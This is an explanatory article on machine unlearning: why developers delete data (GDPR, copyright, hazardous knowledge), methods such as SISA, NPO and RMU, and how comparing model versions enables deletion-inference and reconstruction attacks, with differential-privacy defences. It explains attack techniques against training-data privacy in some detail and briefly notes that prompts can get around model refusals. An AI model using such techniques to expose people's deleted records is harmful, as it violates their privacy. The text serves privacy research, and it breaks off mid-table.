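# How machine unlearning can reveal what was removed from a model

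## What unlearning removes, and who might notice

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects certain data or knowledge. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and privacy law prompted most of the early work, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Unlearning is harder than deleting a row from a database because training adjusts the model's parameters, billions of them in a large model, a little with every batch of records, and no single parameter holds a particular record. To remove something, a developer therefore has to produce a second version of the model, which behaves differently from the first. An outsider can sometimes use that difference to work out what the developer removed.

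### Why developers delete

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The grounds listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include that the company no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the company processed the data unlawfully. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often assume the right covers models already trained on the data, but this is still legally unsettled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 (EDPB, 2024). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) reads it as allowing regulators to order a company to erase certain people's data, a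 whole training set, or the model itself. Deleting a model over one person's request would be extreme, since it was also trained on thousands of other people's data, so engineers look for a narrower remedy.

Copyright is another motive. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Safety is a third. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and proposed unlearning as a way to lower a model's score. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous questions, but a clever prompt can get around a refusal, which wouldn't help if the model lacked the knowledge. Developers could also filter the training data, but *ConceptGuard* (2026) raises two objections. They control little of what arrives with web-scale data or with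 other people's fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set), and a filter that catches a dual-use topic also removes its harmless uses. The paper still treats unlearning as only a candidate remedy, because current methods may obscure the knowledge without removing it.

### A record or a subject

A person who invokes Article 17 wants her own records removed from a model, while a developer worried about bioweapons wants a subject removed, regardless of which records the model learned it from. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first "untraining" and the second "unlearning", though most papers still use "unlearning" for both. Some requests fall between the two, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a growing body of work on one such case, forgetting everything about a named entity.

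Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a developer who wants to remove two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because stars are scarce. Removing the subject "circles and stars" is a much larger job, because the model should then fail on every circle and star, as if the data had never contained any. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with Spiderman: a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him from the training data, and the model might still draw something that looks like him.

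A model that has properly unlearned a record may still label it correctly. Unlearning only has to remove the extra accuracy that came from training on that record. Feldman's memorisation score (2020) measures this extra as the chance that the model labels a record correctly when the record is in the training data, minus the chance when it is not. The difference should be close to zero for a typical picture of a cat, but it is large for a cat mislabelled as a chair, since no model would predict "chair" without training on that record. Removing an unusual record therefore changes the model more than removing an ordinary one, and an observer is more likely to notice.

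Removing a subject poses a different problem, because nobody can list all the records the model learned it from. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a request may concern a fact or a capability whose source records are unknown. The developer then works from samples and hopes that the removal extends to what the model learned from the other records. If it does, the model has a gap in its general knowledge large enough to notice.

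### Original, retrained and unlearned models

The original model is the one the developer trained on all the data. The forget set is the records or texts to be deleted, and the retained data are the rest. A retrained model is one the developer trains from scratch on the retained data alone. An unlearned model is the model that results from the deletion, whatever the method.

Unlearning is judged by comparison with retraining without the forget set. Training involves chance (the starting values, the order of the batches), so two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and a fair comparison must use distributions of models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets the strict standard that training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. Exact unlearning meets this standard by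 retraining, in whole or in part, so that the final model never used the forget set. Many tests of language models check something weaker. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that benchmarks often reward a model for not disclosing the forget set, which it can do while still retaining all the information.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model instead of replacing it. This is far cheaper, and it carries no guarantee that the result equals a retrained model. A few approximate methods do come with a proof of closeness. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a guarantee that one record barely changes the distribution of what the developer releases, and it uses two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set R of possible models,

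P[unlearning gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε · P[retraining gives a model in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Proofs of this kind have mostly stayed with smaller models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observe that the provable methods they review need the second derivatives of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and that computing these is intractable for a large language model.

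### SISA: retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed the best-known way to reduce the computation that exact unlearning requires, called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard, and trains a separate small model on each. The system answers queries by taking a vote among these models. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the record. Slicing reduces the retraining further. Each small model trains on its shard in stages, and the developer saves a copy before each stage, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the model trained on that record.

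With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed 8 deletions from Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's first five guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each small model had too little data to learn from. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced this loss to about 2 points.

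### NPO and RMU: adjusting a language model

For large language models, even partial retraining is usually impractical. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) treats negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as representative of the two main approaches to approximate unlearning. Both methods train the original model further on a loss with two terms, one rewarding it for forgetting the forget set and the other penalising damage to the model's other capabilities.

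NPO lowers the probability that the model gives to forget-set text. If p is that probability under the model in training, q is the probability under the original model, and r = p/q, then the forgetting term is (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], where E is the average over the forget set and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the logarithm is 0.69 at the start, when r = 1. Once r has fallen to 0.01, the logarithm is 0.01 and the term has little further effect on the model. Gradient ascent, an older method, reverses training on the forget set and doesn't weaken in this way as p falls. Zhang and colleagues found that it soon makes a model produce gibberish, and they proved that NPO approaches gradient ascent as β goes to zero.

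RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at its inner layers as it reads. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how the developer draws a random vector u once and pushes the activations for forget-set text towards c·u, a multiple of that vector. The forgetting term is E‖M(x) − c·u‖², where M(x) is the activation for text x at a chosen layer. A second term keeps the activations for other text close to those of the original model. The effect can be obvious in the model's answers. After RMU, the language model Yi-34B responded to a question about a plague attack with a jumble of fragments, but answered one about clustering algorithms coherently.

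*SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, puts NPO among those that aim to remove the knowledge and RMU among those that control behaviour and leave the internal traces in place. Because the survey groups methods by aim, its categories don't show how much either method erases.

### Why a correct deletion can still inform

Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of a ten-person team, 50,000. One person asks to be left out, and the firm publishes the average of the other nine, 48,000. Anyone who has both averages can work out that the missing person earns 68,000, because the ten salaries total 500,000 and the nine total 432,000. The firm correctly computed the second average from nine salaries alone, as in exact unlearning, so a reader who has only that average cannot tell that there was ever a tenth person. The guarantee of exact unlearning likewise covers only the later model taken alone,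 not what an observer can learn by comparing it with the earlier one.

With real models, the usual starting point is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so a simple test is to query the model with the record and check the probability it gives to the right answer. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on people with a certain disease, perhaps to set drug doses. Anyone who finds out that a patient's record was in the training data then knows that the patient has the disease. The EDPB opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that can put people's rights at risk once a model is in use.

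Researchers commonly score such tests by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the test ranks a random true case above a random false one. For example, a test might give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three records that were in the training data, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to three that were not. The true case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false case, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUC averages over records, a test with a middling AUC can still identify a few records almost every time.

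Deletion inference is the attempt to determine whether a record was in the training data and the developer later deleted it. Suppose the original model gave a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.97 and the unlearned model gives it 0.82. For a patient who was never in the data, both models give 0.80. The two patients are hard to tell apart from the unlearned model alone, but comparing the models shows a drop of 0.15 for the first patient and none for the second. In a 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to build the first attack on deleted records.

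### What an observer can learn, and from where

An observer may learn that the developer removed something, whether it removed a given record, or which subject it removed. The signs to look for depend on which versions of the model the observer can access. A two-version observer can query or inspect both the original and the unlearned model, while a single-version observer can access only the unlearned model.

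| What the observer learns | Sign open to a two-version observer | Sign open to a single-version observer |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer removed something | The same questions get different answers from the two models | Outputs or activations show a pattern that untouched models lack (an unlearning trace) |
| Whether the developer removed a given record | Confidence on that record drops from the original to the unlearned model | The model does worse on the record than a retrained model would (over-forgetting) |
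| Which subject the developer removed | The changed answers cluster in one subject | The model is ignorant or incoherent on one subject and competent on its neighbours |

Someone can become a two-version observer without breaking into anything. Anyone can query a public service, store the answers and ask the same questions again after an update, and people who have downloaded an open model can keep the old copy. A changed answer by itself is weak evidence of a deletion, because developers also update models to add data, sometimes in the same step as a deletion. In the salary example, the reader subtracts one total from the other to rebuild the record's content. Researchers call this reconstruction, and it reveals more than whether a record was removed.

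An observer who sees only one version of a model cannot compare it with an earlier one. If a hospital's model is unsure about a patient, the patient's record may have been deleted or may never have been in the training data, and exact unlearning makes the distribution of models the same in both cases. This observer can therefore detect a single deleted record only through a flaw in an approximate method. A missing subject is easier to notice, because even a perfectly retrained model with no virology in its data would have a gap where people expect virology. The observer would still find it hard to tell whether the developer deleted the subject, filtered it out before training, or never had much of it.

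## What can be proved about releasing two versions of a model

In the salary example, the reader could recover the leaver's exact pay because an average is a simple function of the data. A trained model is a more complicated function, and *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) examines how much an observer can still learn about the deleted data. It assumes exact unlearning by full retraining with fresh randomness, so the observer can't exploit a flaw in the unlearning and can only compare the two models.

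### Deletion inference as a game

Cryptographers define secure encryption by a game that an eavesdropper should not be able to win more often than by guessing. Gao and colleagues define deletion inference in the same way:

1. A referee draws a dataset, picks two of its records at random and shows both to the observer.
2. The referee trains the original model on the whole dataset and lets the observer query it.
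3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two records, retrains without it, and lets the observer query the retrained model instead.
4. The observer names the record that has gone.

The observer knows from the start that one of two records will be deleted and has to find out which, so a random guess is right half the time. In a harder version, the observer sees the two inputs (a patient's measurements, say) without their labels (the diagnosis).

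In the main attack, the observer measures the loss on both candidates before and after the deletion, and picks the one whose loss rose more as the deleted one. For example, a straight line fitted by least squares to the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,5) has slope 1.6 and intercept −0.4. If the developer deletes (3,5) and refits, the line runs exactly through the other three points, with slope 1 and intercept 0. The squared error at (3,5) rises from 0.36 to 4, while the squared error at (2,2) falls from 0.64 to 0. An observer choosing between those two points would correctly pick (3,5).

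Gao and colleagues proved that, if each model minimises total loss on its training data, retraining without a record cannot lower that record's loss or raise the total loss on the retained records. The retrained model has the lowest possible total over the retained records, so that total cannot be higher than it was under the original model. The original model has the lowest possible total over all the records, so the deleted record's loss must rise by at least as much as the total for the others falls. Otherwise, the retrained model would have a lower total over all the records than the original. In the example, the deleted point's loss rises by 3.64 and the other three losses fall by a total of 0.84.

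This proof covers the retained records only on average, so the loss on a particular retained record could still rise more than the loss on the deleted one. In experiments with 1,000 rounds of the game on each of two small datasets, one of Boston house prices and one of diabetes patients, the observer won 99.8% of the time against linear regression. Against a small neural network, the observer won 80.4% of rounds on the house prices and 72.2% on the patients. Across four other datasets, the observer won 69.1% to 88.3% of rounds against logistic regression, a simple classifier, and every round against decision trees. All these datasets were small (5,000 records at most), which helps the observer because each record has more weight in the model. But the attack also picked out most deletions from image classifiers trained on 15,000 or more pictures, even when the developer removed 100 pictures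 at once.

An observer could instead run an ordinary membership test on the two candidates. Gao and colleagues tried this on the image classifiers and found it much weaker than comparing losses directly.

### Rebuilding a record from a nearest-neighbour model

Deletion reconstruction is a harder game. The referee shows the observer no candidates, and the observer must produce the deleted record or something close to it, by a distance measure fixed in advance. Anyone who can do this can also win the first game. Suppose a method produces a result within distance r of the deleted record 90% of the time, and 99% of pairs of records are more than 2r apart. The observer can then run the method, pick the candidate within r of the result, and be right at least 89% of the time.

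The clearest case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training record. When the developer deletes a record, the inputs that were closest to it get the label of their next-closest record instead, so some of them change label. The observer sends the same large batch of inputs to both models and keeps those whose label changed, which are scattered around the deleted record. If the inputs are strings of bits, such as black-and-white images, the observer then estimates the deleted record by taking a majority vote among the kept inputs at each position.

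For example, suppose the training records are 000 and 111, with different labels. The region of 000 contains 000, 001, 010 and 100. After the developer deletes 000, these four strings change label. At each position, three of the four have a 0, so the vote returns 000.

Gao and colleagues proved that when every record has its own label, the vote never favors the wrong bit. If a string in the region differs from the deleted record at some position, flipping that bit moves the string one step closer to the deleted record and at most one step closer to any other, so it stays in the region. Each string that disagrees at that position can therefore be paired with one that agrees, which means at least half of the region agrees with the deleted record. When every label is unique, however, the original model alone is enough to map the regions, so the deletion reveals nothing more.

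They therefore tested the attack where many images share a label and a single model reveals little. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols, and labelled each symbol only by its language. The attack rebuilt 40 of 100 deleted images well enough to recognise. The classifier assigned the right language to 35 of those 40 reconstructions, compared with 1 for the same attack without a deletion. Looking for what changed between versions also recovered whole deleted sentences from simple models of word sequences.

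An observer who already knows the deleted person's features can use the two models to estimate the label more accurately than with either model alone. In the four-point example, the prediction at x = 3 drops from 4.4 to 3 after the deletion. The true value had pulled the original model upwards, so it probably lies above 4.4 (it is 5). Gao and colleagues extrapolated in this way from linear regression and cut the error by around 70% compared with the better of the two models' predictions, though they used the best step size for each dataset.

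### Solving for a deleted record in linear regression

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the change in a linear regression model's parameters reveals the deleted record almost directly. An observer who can read the parameters therefore doesn't need scattered queries.

Write each record as a list of features x, ending in a constant 1 for the intercept, together with an outcome y. Let b_before and b_after be the parameters of the two models, and let C be the sum of x times x-transpose over all the records, including the deleted one. Least squares gives

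C · b_before = Σ xᵢyᵢ.

Deleting the record (x, y) takes one term away from each side:

(C − x xᵀ) · b_after = Σ xᵢyᵢ − x y.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and tidying up leaves

C · (b_before − b_after) = x · (y − x·b_after).

The bracket on the right is a single number, the error that the later model makes on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in parameters by C therefore gives the observer x multiplied by this error. The last entry of x is 1, so the last entry of the result is the error itself. Dividing the result by the error gives x, and adding the error to the later model's prediction for x gives y.

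The four points make this concrete. Slope and intercept changed from (1.6, −0.4) to (1, 0), a difference of (0.6, −0.4). The squares of the four x-values sum to 14, the x-values themselves sum to 6, and there are four records, so C = [[14, 6], [6, 4]]. Then

14 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = 6 and 6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 2.

The result is (6, 2). Dividing by the last entry gives x = 6/2 = 3. The later model predicts 3 at that point, and the error is 2, so y = 5. The observer has recovered (3, 5) without seeing a training record.

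A deleted record stays hidden only if it lies exactly on the later line. If the deleted point had been (3,3), the two lines would have been identical, and the observer would have learned at most that the point was somewhere on that line.

The observer doesn't know C, which depends on the private records. Bertran and colleagues replace it with the same sum over public records drawn from the same population. A public sample twice as large roughly doubles every entry, but the doubling cancels when the observer divides by the last entry, so x is still correct. To recover y as well, the observer has to scale the sum to the number of private records. Differences between the public and private values do cause errors. With public x-values of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the calculation above gives about 3.8 instead of 3. Large samples from one population differ much less than these two sets of four points.

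Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on 2018 US census survey data from New York, California and Texas, with models that predict a person's income. The models used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large parameters. The penalty changes the equation only by adding a term to C. The observer didn't know the size of this term and assumed it was zero, but reconstruction was still nearly perfect.

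Few people would have thought these models risky. They explained only about 28% to 31% of the variation in income. The researchers trained 64 comparison models to run a strong membership inference attack on a single model, and the attack did little better than guessing whether a person was in the data. But an observer with two models could reconstruct that person's record.

### From linear regression to images

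Other models have no exact formula for the change, but Bertran and colleagues approximate it with Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum from slopes and curvature. At the original model's parameters the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so the gradient of the retained records is exactly minus the gradient of the deleted one. A Newton step from there towards the retrained model is that gradient divided by the curvature. Turned around, this gives

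n · H · (b_before − b_after) ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the deleted record),

where n is the number of retained records and H is the matrix of second derivatives of their average loss. The observer again estimates H from public data. This does the job because, in a model with a single linear layer, a record's gradient is a multiple of the record.

For a classifier with several classes, the gradient also reveals the label. Its entry for each class's constant term is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative entry.

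The image experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Half of each dataset served as private training data and half as the observer's public sample. In every trial the developer deleted one image and retrained in full, so the attack did not rely on incomplete unlearning. Some of the models first passed each image through a fixed random transformation into 4,096 numbers. For these models, the attack recovered the transformed image, and the observer had to search for an image that would produce it. On all three datasets, the reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either of two simple guesses: the average public image, and the public image whose prediction had changed most. Many of the digits and clothes are easy to recognise. None of the CIFAR-10 models labelled more than 50.4% of test images correctly,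 so a developer can't rely on a model's low accuracy to protect its data.

The method did only about as well as the second of those guesses when used against support vector machines (another kind of simple classifier) that predicted income level from randomly transformed survey data.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the models people worry about. The observer needs the parameters of both versions, which a company that sells access through an interface does not release. The observer must also know the random transformation, if there is one, and have public data that resemble the private data. The derivation also assumes a single deletion. If the developer removes two records at once, the right-hand side of the regression equation becomes the sum of both, each multiplied by its own error, and one equation can't separate them. Processing deletions in batches therefore gives some protection,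 but no guarantee.

The biggest limit is the kind of model. A linear regression has one best solution, so retraining changes the parameters only because the data changed. With a deep network, chance differences between two training runs would hide the effect of removing one record. Approximate unlearning stays near the original model, so it may make that effect easier to detect than retraining would. However, the update also contains adjustments that preserve performance on the retained data. *WARP* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack that filters out these adjustments before looking for the deleted record, and reports that the filtering helped across several models and datasets.

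### People who asked for nothing

The risks discussed so far are to the person who requested deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deletion can also expose people whose data remains.

Their simplest example is a median. Suppose five people earn 30, 41, 50, 62 and 70 thousand, and a firm publishes the median, 50 thousand. The person earning 70 thousand then asks to be left out. If the median of an even number of values is defined as the lower of the two middle ones, the new median is 41 thousand, which is the salary of someone who made no request. The person who left could not have learned that salary without leaving.

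Cohen and colleagues grant that a median is bad for privacy anyway, since the first release already gives away one person's exact salary, so they look for a task that is safe to carry out once. They prove that there is a task that a developer can complete once under strong differential privacy, but that becomes unsafe if the developer repeats it correctly after every deletion. Someone who controls only a few of the records can then rebuild almost all the others just by deleting his own. The number of records he needs can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

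The proof builds on a result by Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), who found a fixed list of n counting questions ("how many of the records have this property?") from which an attacker can rebuild almost a whole dataset if the typical error in the answers is well below √n. To answer the whole list privately, a developer must add enough noise to make the attack fail. Answering a batch of t questions privately requires noise of only about √t, so the answers stay useful when t is much smaller than n.

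Cohen and colleagues design their task around that difference. The dataset contains ordinary records and some dummies, and the number of dummies decides which batch of questions the developer has to answer. The batches are spaced widely enough that a rough, private count of the dummies picks the right one. Running the task once reveals noisy answers to one batch, which harms nobody. But an attacker who has planted the dummies can delete them in steps, and each step reveals answers to the next batch. With a million questions in batches of ten thousand, and thirty dummies per step, 3,000 planted records are enough to go through all hundred batches. The attacker then has useful answers to every question and can use Dwork and Yekhanin's method to reconstruct the data.

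The task is artificial, and the theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is common. Still, any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies also allows this outcome, and most definitions in the literature are of that kind. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), a later theory paper, attributes the problem to the definition, because perfect retraining determines what the outputs are, but privacy depends on what they reveal.

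Some evidence suggests that more ordinary methods have the problem too. Cohen and colleagues simulated k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around moving centres, with two groups of points on a line. When an attacker deletes one of his own points, a centre shifts, and sometimes exactly one point belonging to someone else then moves to the other group. The attacker can calculate where that point lies from the old and new centres. In the simulations this happened several times in a run. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms on six datasets and reports that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify by membership inference.

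Cohen and colleagues replace perfect retraining with a definition that protects the people whose records remain. A method is safe for the undeleted, up to k deletions, if someone who has only the first release and the values of the deleted records could produce the whole series of later releases, or a series with nearly the same distribution. The later releases then reveal nothing about the remaining people that this person couldn't already work out. Stricter versions cover an attacker who decides what to delete next after seeing each release.

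An exact total passes this test. In the salary example of the first section, anyone who knows the first total, 500,000, and the leaver's salary, 68,000, can work out the second total from those two numbers alone. The median fails the test, because 41 can't be worked out from 50 and 70.

A noisy total also satisfies the definition, although it protects only the people who stay. Suppose the firm adds random noise to the first total and publishes 590,000. When the leaver goes, it subtracts her salary of 68,000 and publishes 522,000. The noise still hides the salaries of the nine who remain, but anyone who subtracts the second total from the first cancels the noise and gets the leaver's exact salary. Cohen and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that a person may choose to delete her data knowing the risk, whereas the people who stay have made no such choice. That defence depends on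 people being warned, since someone invoking the right to erasure is unlikely to expect that doing so will reveal her record.

### What differential privacy guarantees

If the firm drew fresh noise for the second total instead, the noise would no longer cancel. Differential privacy turns this idea into a bound on every possible test. Following the definition in Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

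P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Now let an observer devise any test whatever for whether a person's record was in the data, and let S be the outputs on which the test answers "yes". Let D contain the record and D′ not. The inequality then limits the share of true cases the test can find:

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

With ε = 0.7, e^ε is about 2.01, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of the people who were never in the data can correctly flag at most about 2% of those who were, plus δ.

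Now suppose the developer releases two versions, each trained from scratch with this guarantee and its own fresh randomness, and deletes one person's record in between. An observer wants to know whether her record was deleted or was never there. Only the first release's distribution differs between these two cases. The second is trained independently on the same data in both, so it doesn't help the observer. The limit for the deleted record is therefore still about 2%. The same reasoning applies if the observer knows her record was used for the first version and wants to know whether it was deleted before the second, because then only the second release's distribution differs.

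If a person stays, both releases use their data. Each release can contribute a factor of 2.01, so the limit becomes e^1.4 × 1%, or about 4%, plus about 2δ. Under this scheme, the guarantee is therefore weaker for the people who stay than for the person who leaves.

The limit gets weaker with every further version. By this simple multiplication it reaches 67% after six releases, and after the seventh it passes 100% and rules out nothing. More careful accounting slows the growth but doesn't stop it. For a deleted record, only the releases made while it was still in the data count. The task that Cohen and colleagues designed relies on this accumulation, since each release is private but the long series is not. A developer can instead require all the releases together to satisfy differential privacy, which would block their attack, but for some problems this makes the answers much less accurate.

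A developer who reuses the random choices of the first training run in the second cannot rely on the 2% limit. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which each release is harmless alone but the two together reveal the deleted record. A program first publishes a random string of bits, such as 0110, which has nothing to do with the data. When a user deletes the record 1010, the program flips the bits of its first string wherever the record has a 1, and publishes 1100. That string is also completely random when seen alone. But the two strings differ exactly where the deleted record has a 1, so anyone who has both can recover the record. A guarantee about each version separately is therefore not enough to protect deleted data when both versions are released.

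The bound is valuable because it covers every test, including ones nobody has thought of, and holds even if the observer has all the parameters. Chen and colleagues had already found in 2020 that differential privacy could defeat their own attack, but an experiment covers only the attacks it tries. Gao and colleagues prove a broader result. They call a system compliant if no observer can tell which of two records a user has deleted. Compliance rules out all the attacks in their paper, and strong enough differential privacy achieves it. Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement too strict to impose on every system, because it forbids reporting an exact total, and even running a public noticeboard where people can take down their own messages.

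The price is accuracy. If the privacy is strong enough, a model is already close to what it would have been without a handful of its records, and the developer can leave it unchanged when people ask to be deleted. There is then no second version to compare. Huang and Canonne worked out how many deletions a developer can honour if the only thing kept from training is the model. For a broad class of simple models (those with convex losses) the number is proportional to

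n · ε · α / √(d · log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of training records, d the number of parameters and α the extra error that the developer will accept. They also proved that no method of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. A model with a hundred times as many parameters can therefore honour only a tenth as many deletions, which is bad news for large models.

### Requests that depend on the published model

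All the guarantees for exact unlearning in the first section hold only if people decide whether to delete their data without regard to the published model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that real users may base their decision on the model. For example, if security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are the most likely to ask for deletion.

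Gupta and colleagues use a toy case to prove that SISA, which retrains only the shard a deleted record belonged to, fails under such requests. The training data hold exactly two copies of every example, and SISA splits the records at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples in its shard and "don't know" for all others. The system takes a majority vote, so it gets an example right only when the two copies fell into different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the examples.

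Suppose there are 300 examples and the system gets 200 right. The owners of those 200 then ask for deletion, perhaps because they dislike being recognised. SISA removes their records and retrains the shards. The remaining 100 examples are those with both copies in one shard, so each gets one correct vote and two "don't know" votes, and the system gets them all wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide the records among the shards again, and the new model would get about two thirds of the 100 right. Anyone who can query the system with those examples can tell the difference, even though SISA never uses a deleted record again.

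The guarantee breaks because it assumes that records are split into shards at random. The published answers revealed something about the split, and the deletion requests depended on those answers, so the remaining records were no longer randomly arranged. Their arrangement leaves traces of the deleted people in the final model.

Experiments with neural networks gave the same result in a less artificial setting. Gupta and colleagues trained SISA on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with two shards and with six, and made the shards' models public. They guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model gave its label the highest confidence, relying on the same overconfidence that membership inference exploits. They then deleted every record they had guessed was in the first half of the shards and checked whether the models from that half had become less accurate than the others. After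 full retraining, this should happen half the time, since the shards are interchangeable. With SISA, the rate was clearly different from half.

The repair again uses differential privacy, this time to protect the method's random choices instead of the training records. If the published answers reveal very little about how the developer split the data, then requests based on those answers can't depend much on the split either. Gupta and colleagues prove that any guarantee that holds for requests made without knowledge of the model then also holds, slightly weakened, for requests that respond to it. In their version, the system adds noise to each vote. Every answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer has to retrain everything with a new split.

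The researchers acknowledge that the constants in the theorem are too large to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In the experiments, though, modest noise during training was enough to defeat the attack, and it reduced accuracy only modestly. Methods that use no randomness, or that draw it only after the request arrives, don't have this problem. Full retraining with fresh randomness is one such method, so a developer who can do it needs no fix for requests of this kind, but an observer can still compare the two versions.

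## Experiments on classifiers before and after a deletion

An observer needs a regression model's parameters from before and after a deletion to rebuild the deleted record. Users of a commercial model usually see only its answers, but Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that the answers can be enough to tell whether the developer deleted a given record. Their observer already has the record and sends it to both versions of the model, and each version returns a probability for each class. In most of the experiments, the developer deletes one record and retrains from scratch, so the later version was never trained on that record.

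### Learning what a deletion looks like

A drop in confidence from 0.97 to 0.82 might be typical of a deleted record in one kind of model and mere noise in another. The observer therefore trains models of his own, called shadow models, and deletes records from them to learn how the answers change:

1. He collects a shadow dataset that resembles the developer's data and sets a fifth of it aside.
2. He trains a shadow original model on records from the other four fifths.
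3. He deletes one of those records and retrains, then does the same for other records. This gives him many shadow unlearned models, each lacking one record.
4. He sends each deleted record to the shadow models from before and after its deletion, and saves the two answers as an example of a deletion. He does the same with records he set aside, which neither model used, to get examples of no deletion.
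5. He trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of example apart, and then gives it the two answers from the developer's real models.

Chen and colleagues used 20 shadow original models and made 100 deletions from each, which required 2,000 retrainings. A real observer could use far fewer. Against a decision tree, five shadow original models worked about as well as a hundred, and the number of deletions from each hardly mattered.

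The shadow models don't have to match the real ones closely. With shadow decision trees trained on Instagram check-ins in New York, the attack reached an AUC of 0.944 against trees trained on data from the same city and 0.931 against trees trained on check-ins in Los Angeles. With logistic regression for the shadow models, it reached 0.927 against the New York trees.

### Five ways to combine two answers

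The attack classifier takes the model's outputs from before and after a deletion in a fixed format, and Chen and colleagues compared five formats. Suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses. For one patient's record, it outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 before the deletion and 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15 after it.

| Format | What the attack classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Direct concatenation | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05, 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 |
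| Sorted concatenation | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05, 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Direct difference | −0.10, 0.20, −0.10 |
| Sorted difference | 0.20, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.245 |

Sorting puts the original model's class probabilities in descending order and lists the later model's probabilities in the same class order. Sorting improved the attack, probably because a drop in the probability of the original model's top class then always appears first, whichever diagnosis that class represents.

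Concatenation keeps the level of confidence, which the differences discard. The level is useful against an overfitted model, one that does much better on its training data than on new data, because high confidence alone is then a sign of membership. The differences worked better against models that generalise well, where the level is little help.

### Measuring what the deletion adds

If an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model already identifies a record, the deletion reveals little more. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much better the two-version attack does. For each record, let m and u be the confidence of the ordinary attack and the two-version attack, respectively, that the record was in the original training data. The gain is u − m if the record was in the data and m − u if it was not. Degradation Count is the share of records with a positive gain, and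 Degradation Rate is the average gain.

Four invented records show the calculation:

| Record | Truth | m | u | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the data, then deleted | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| B | In the data, then deleted | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C | Never in the data | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
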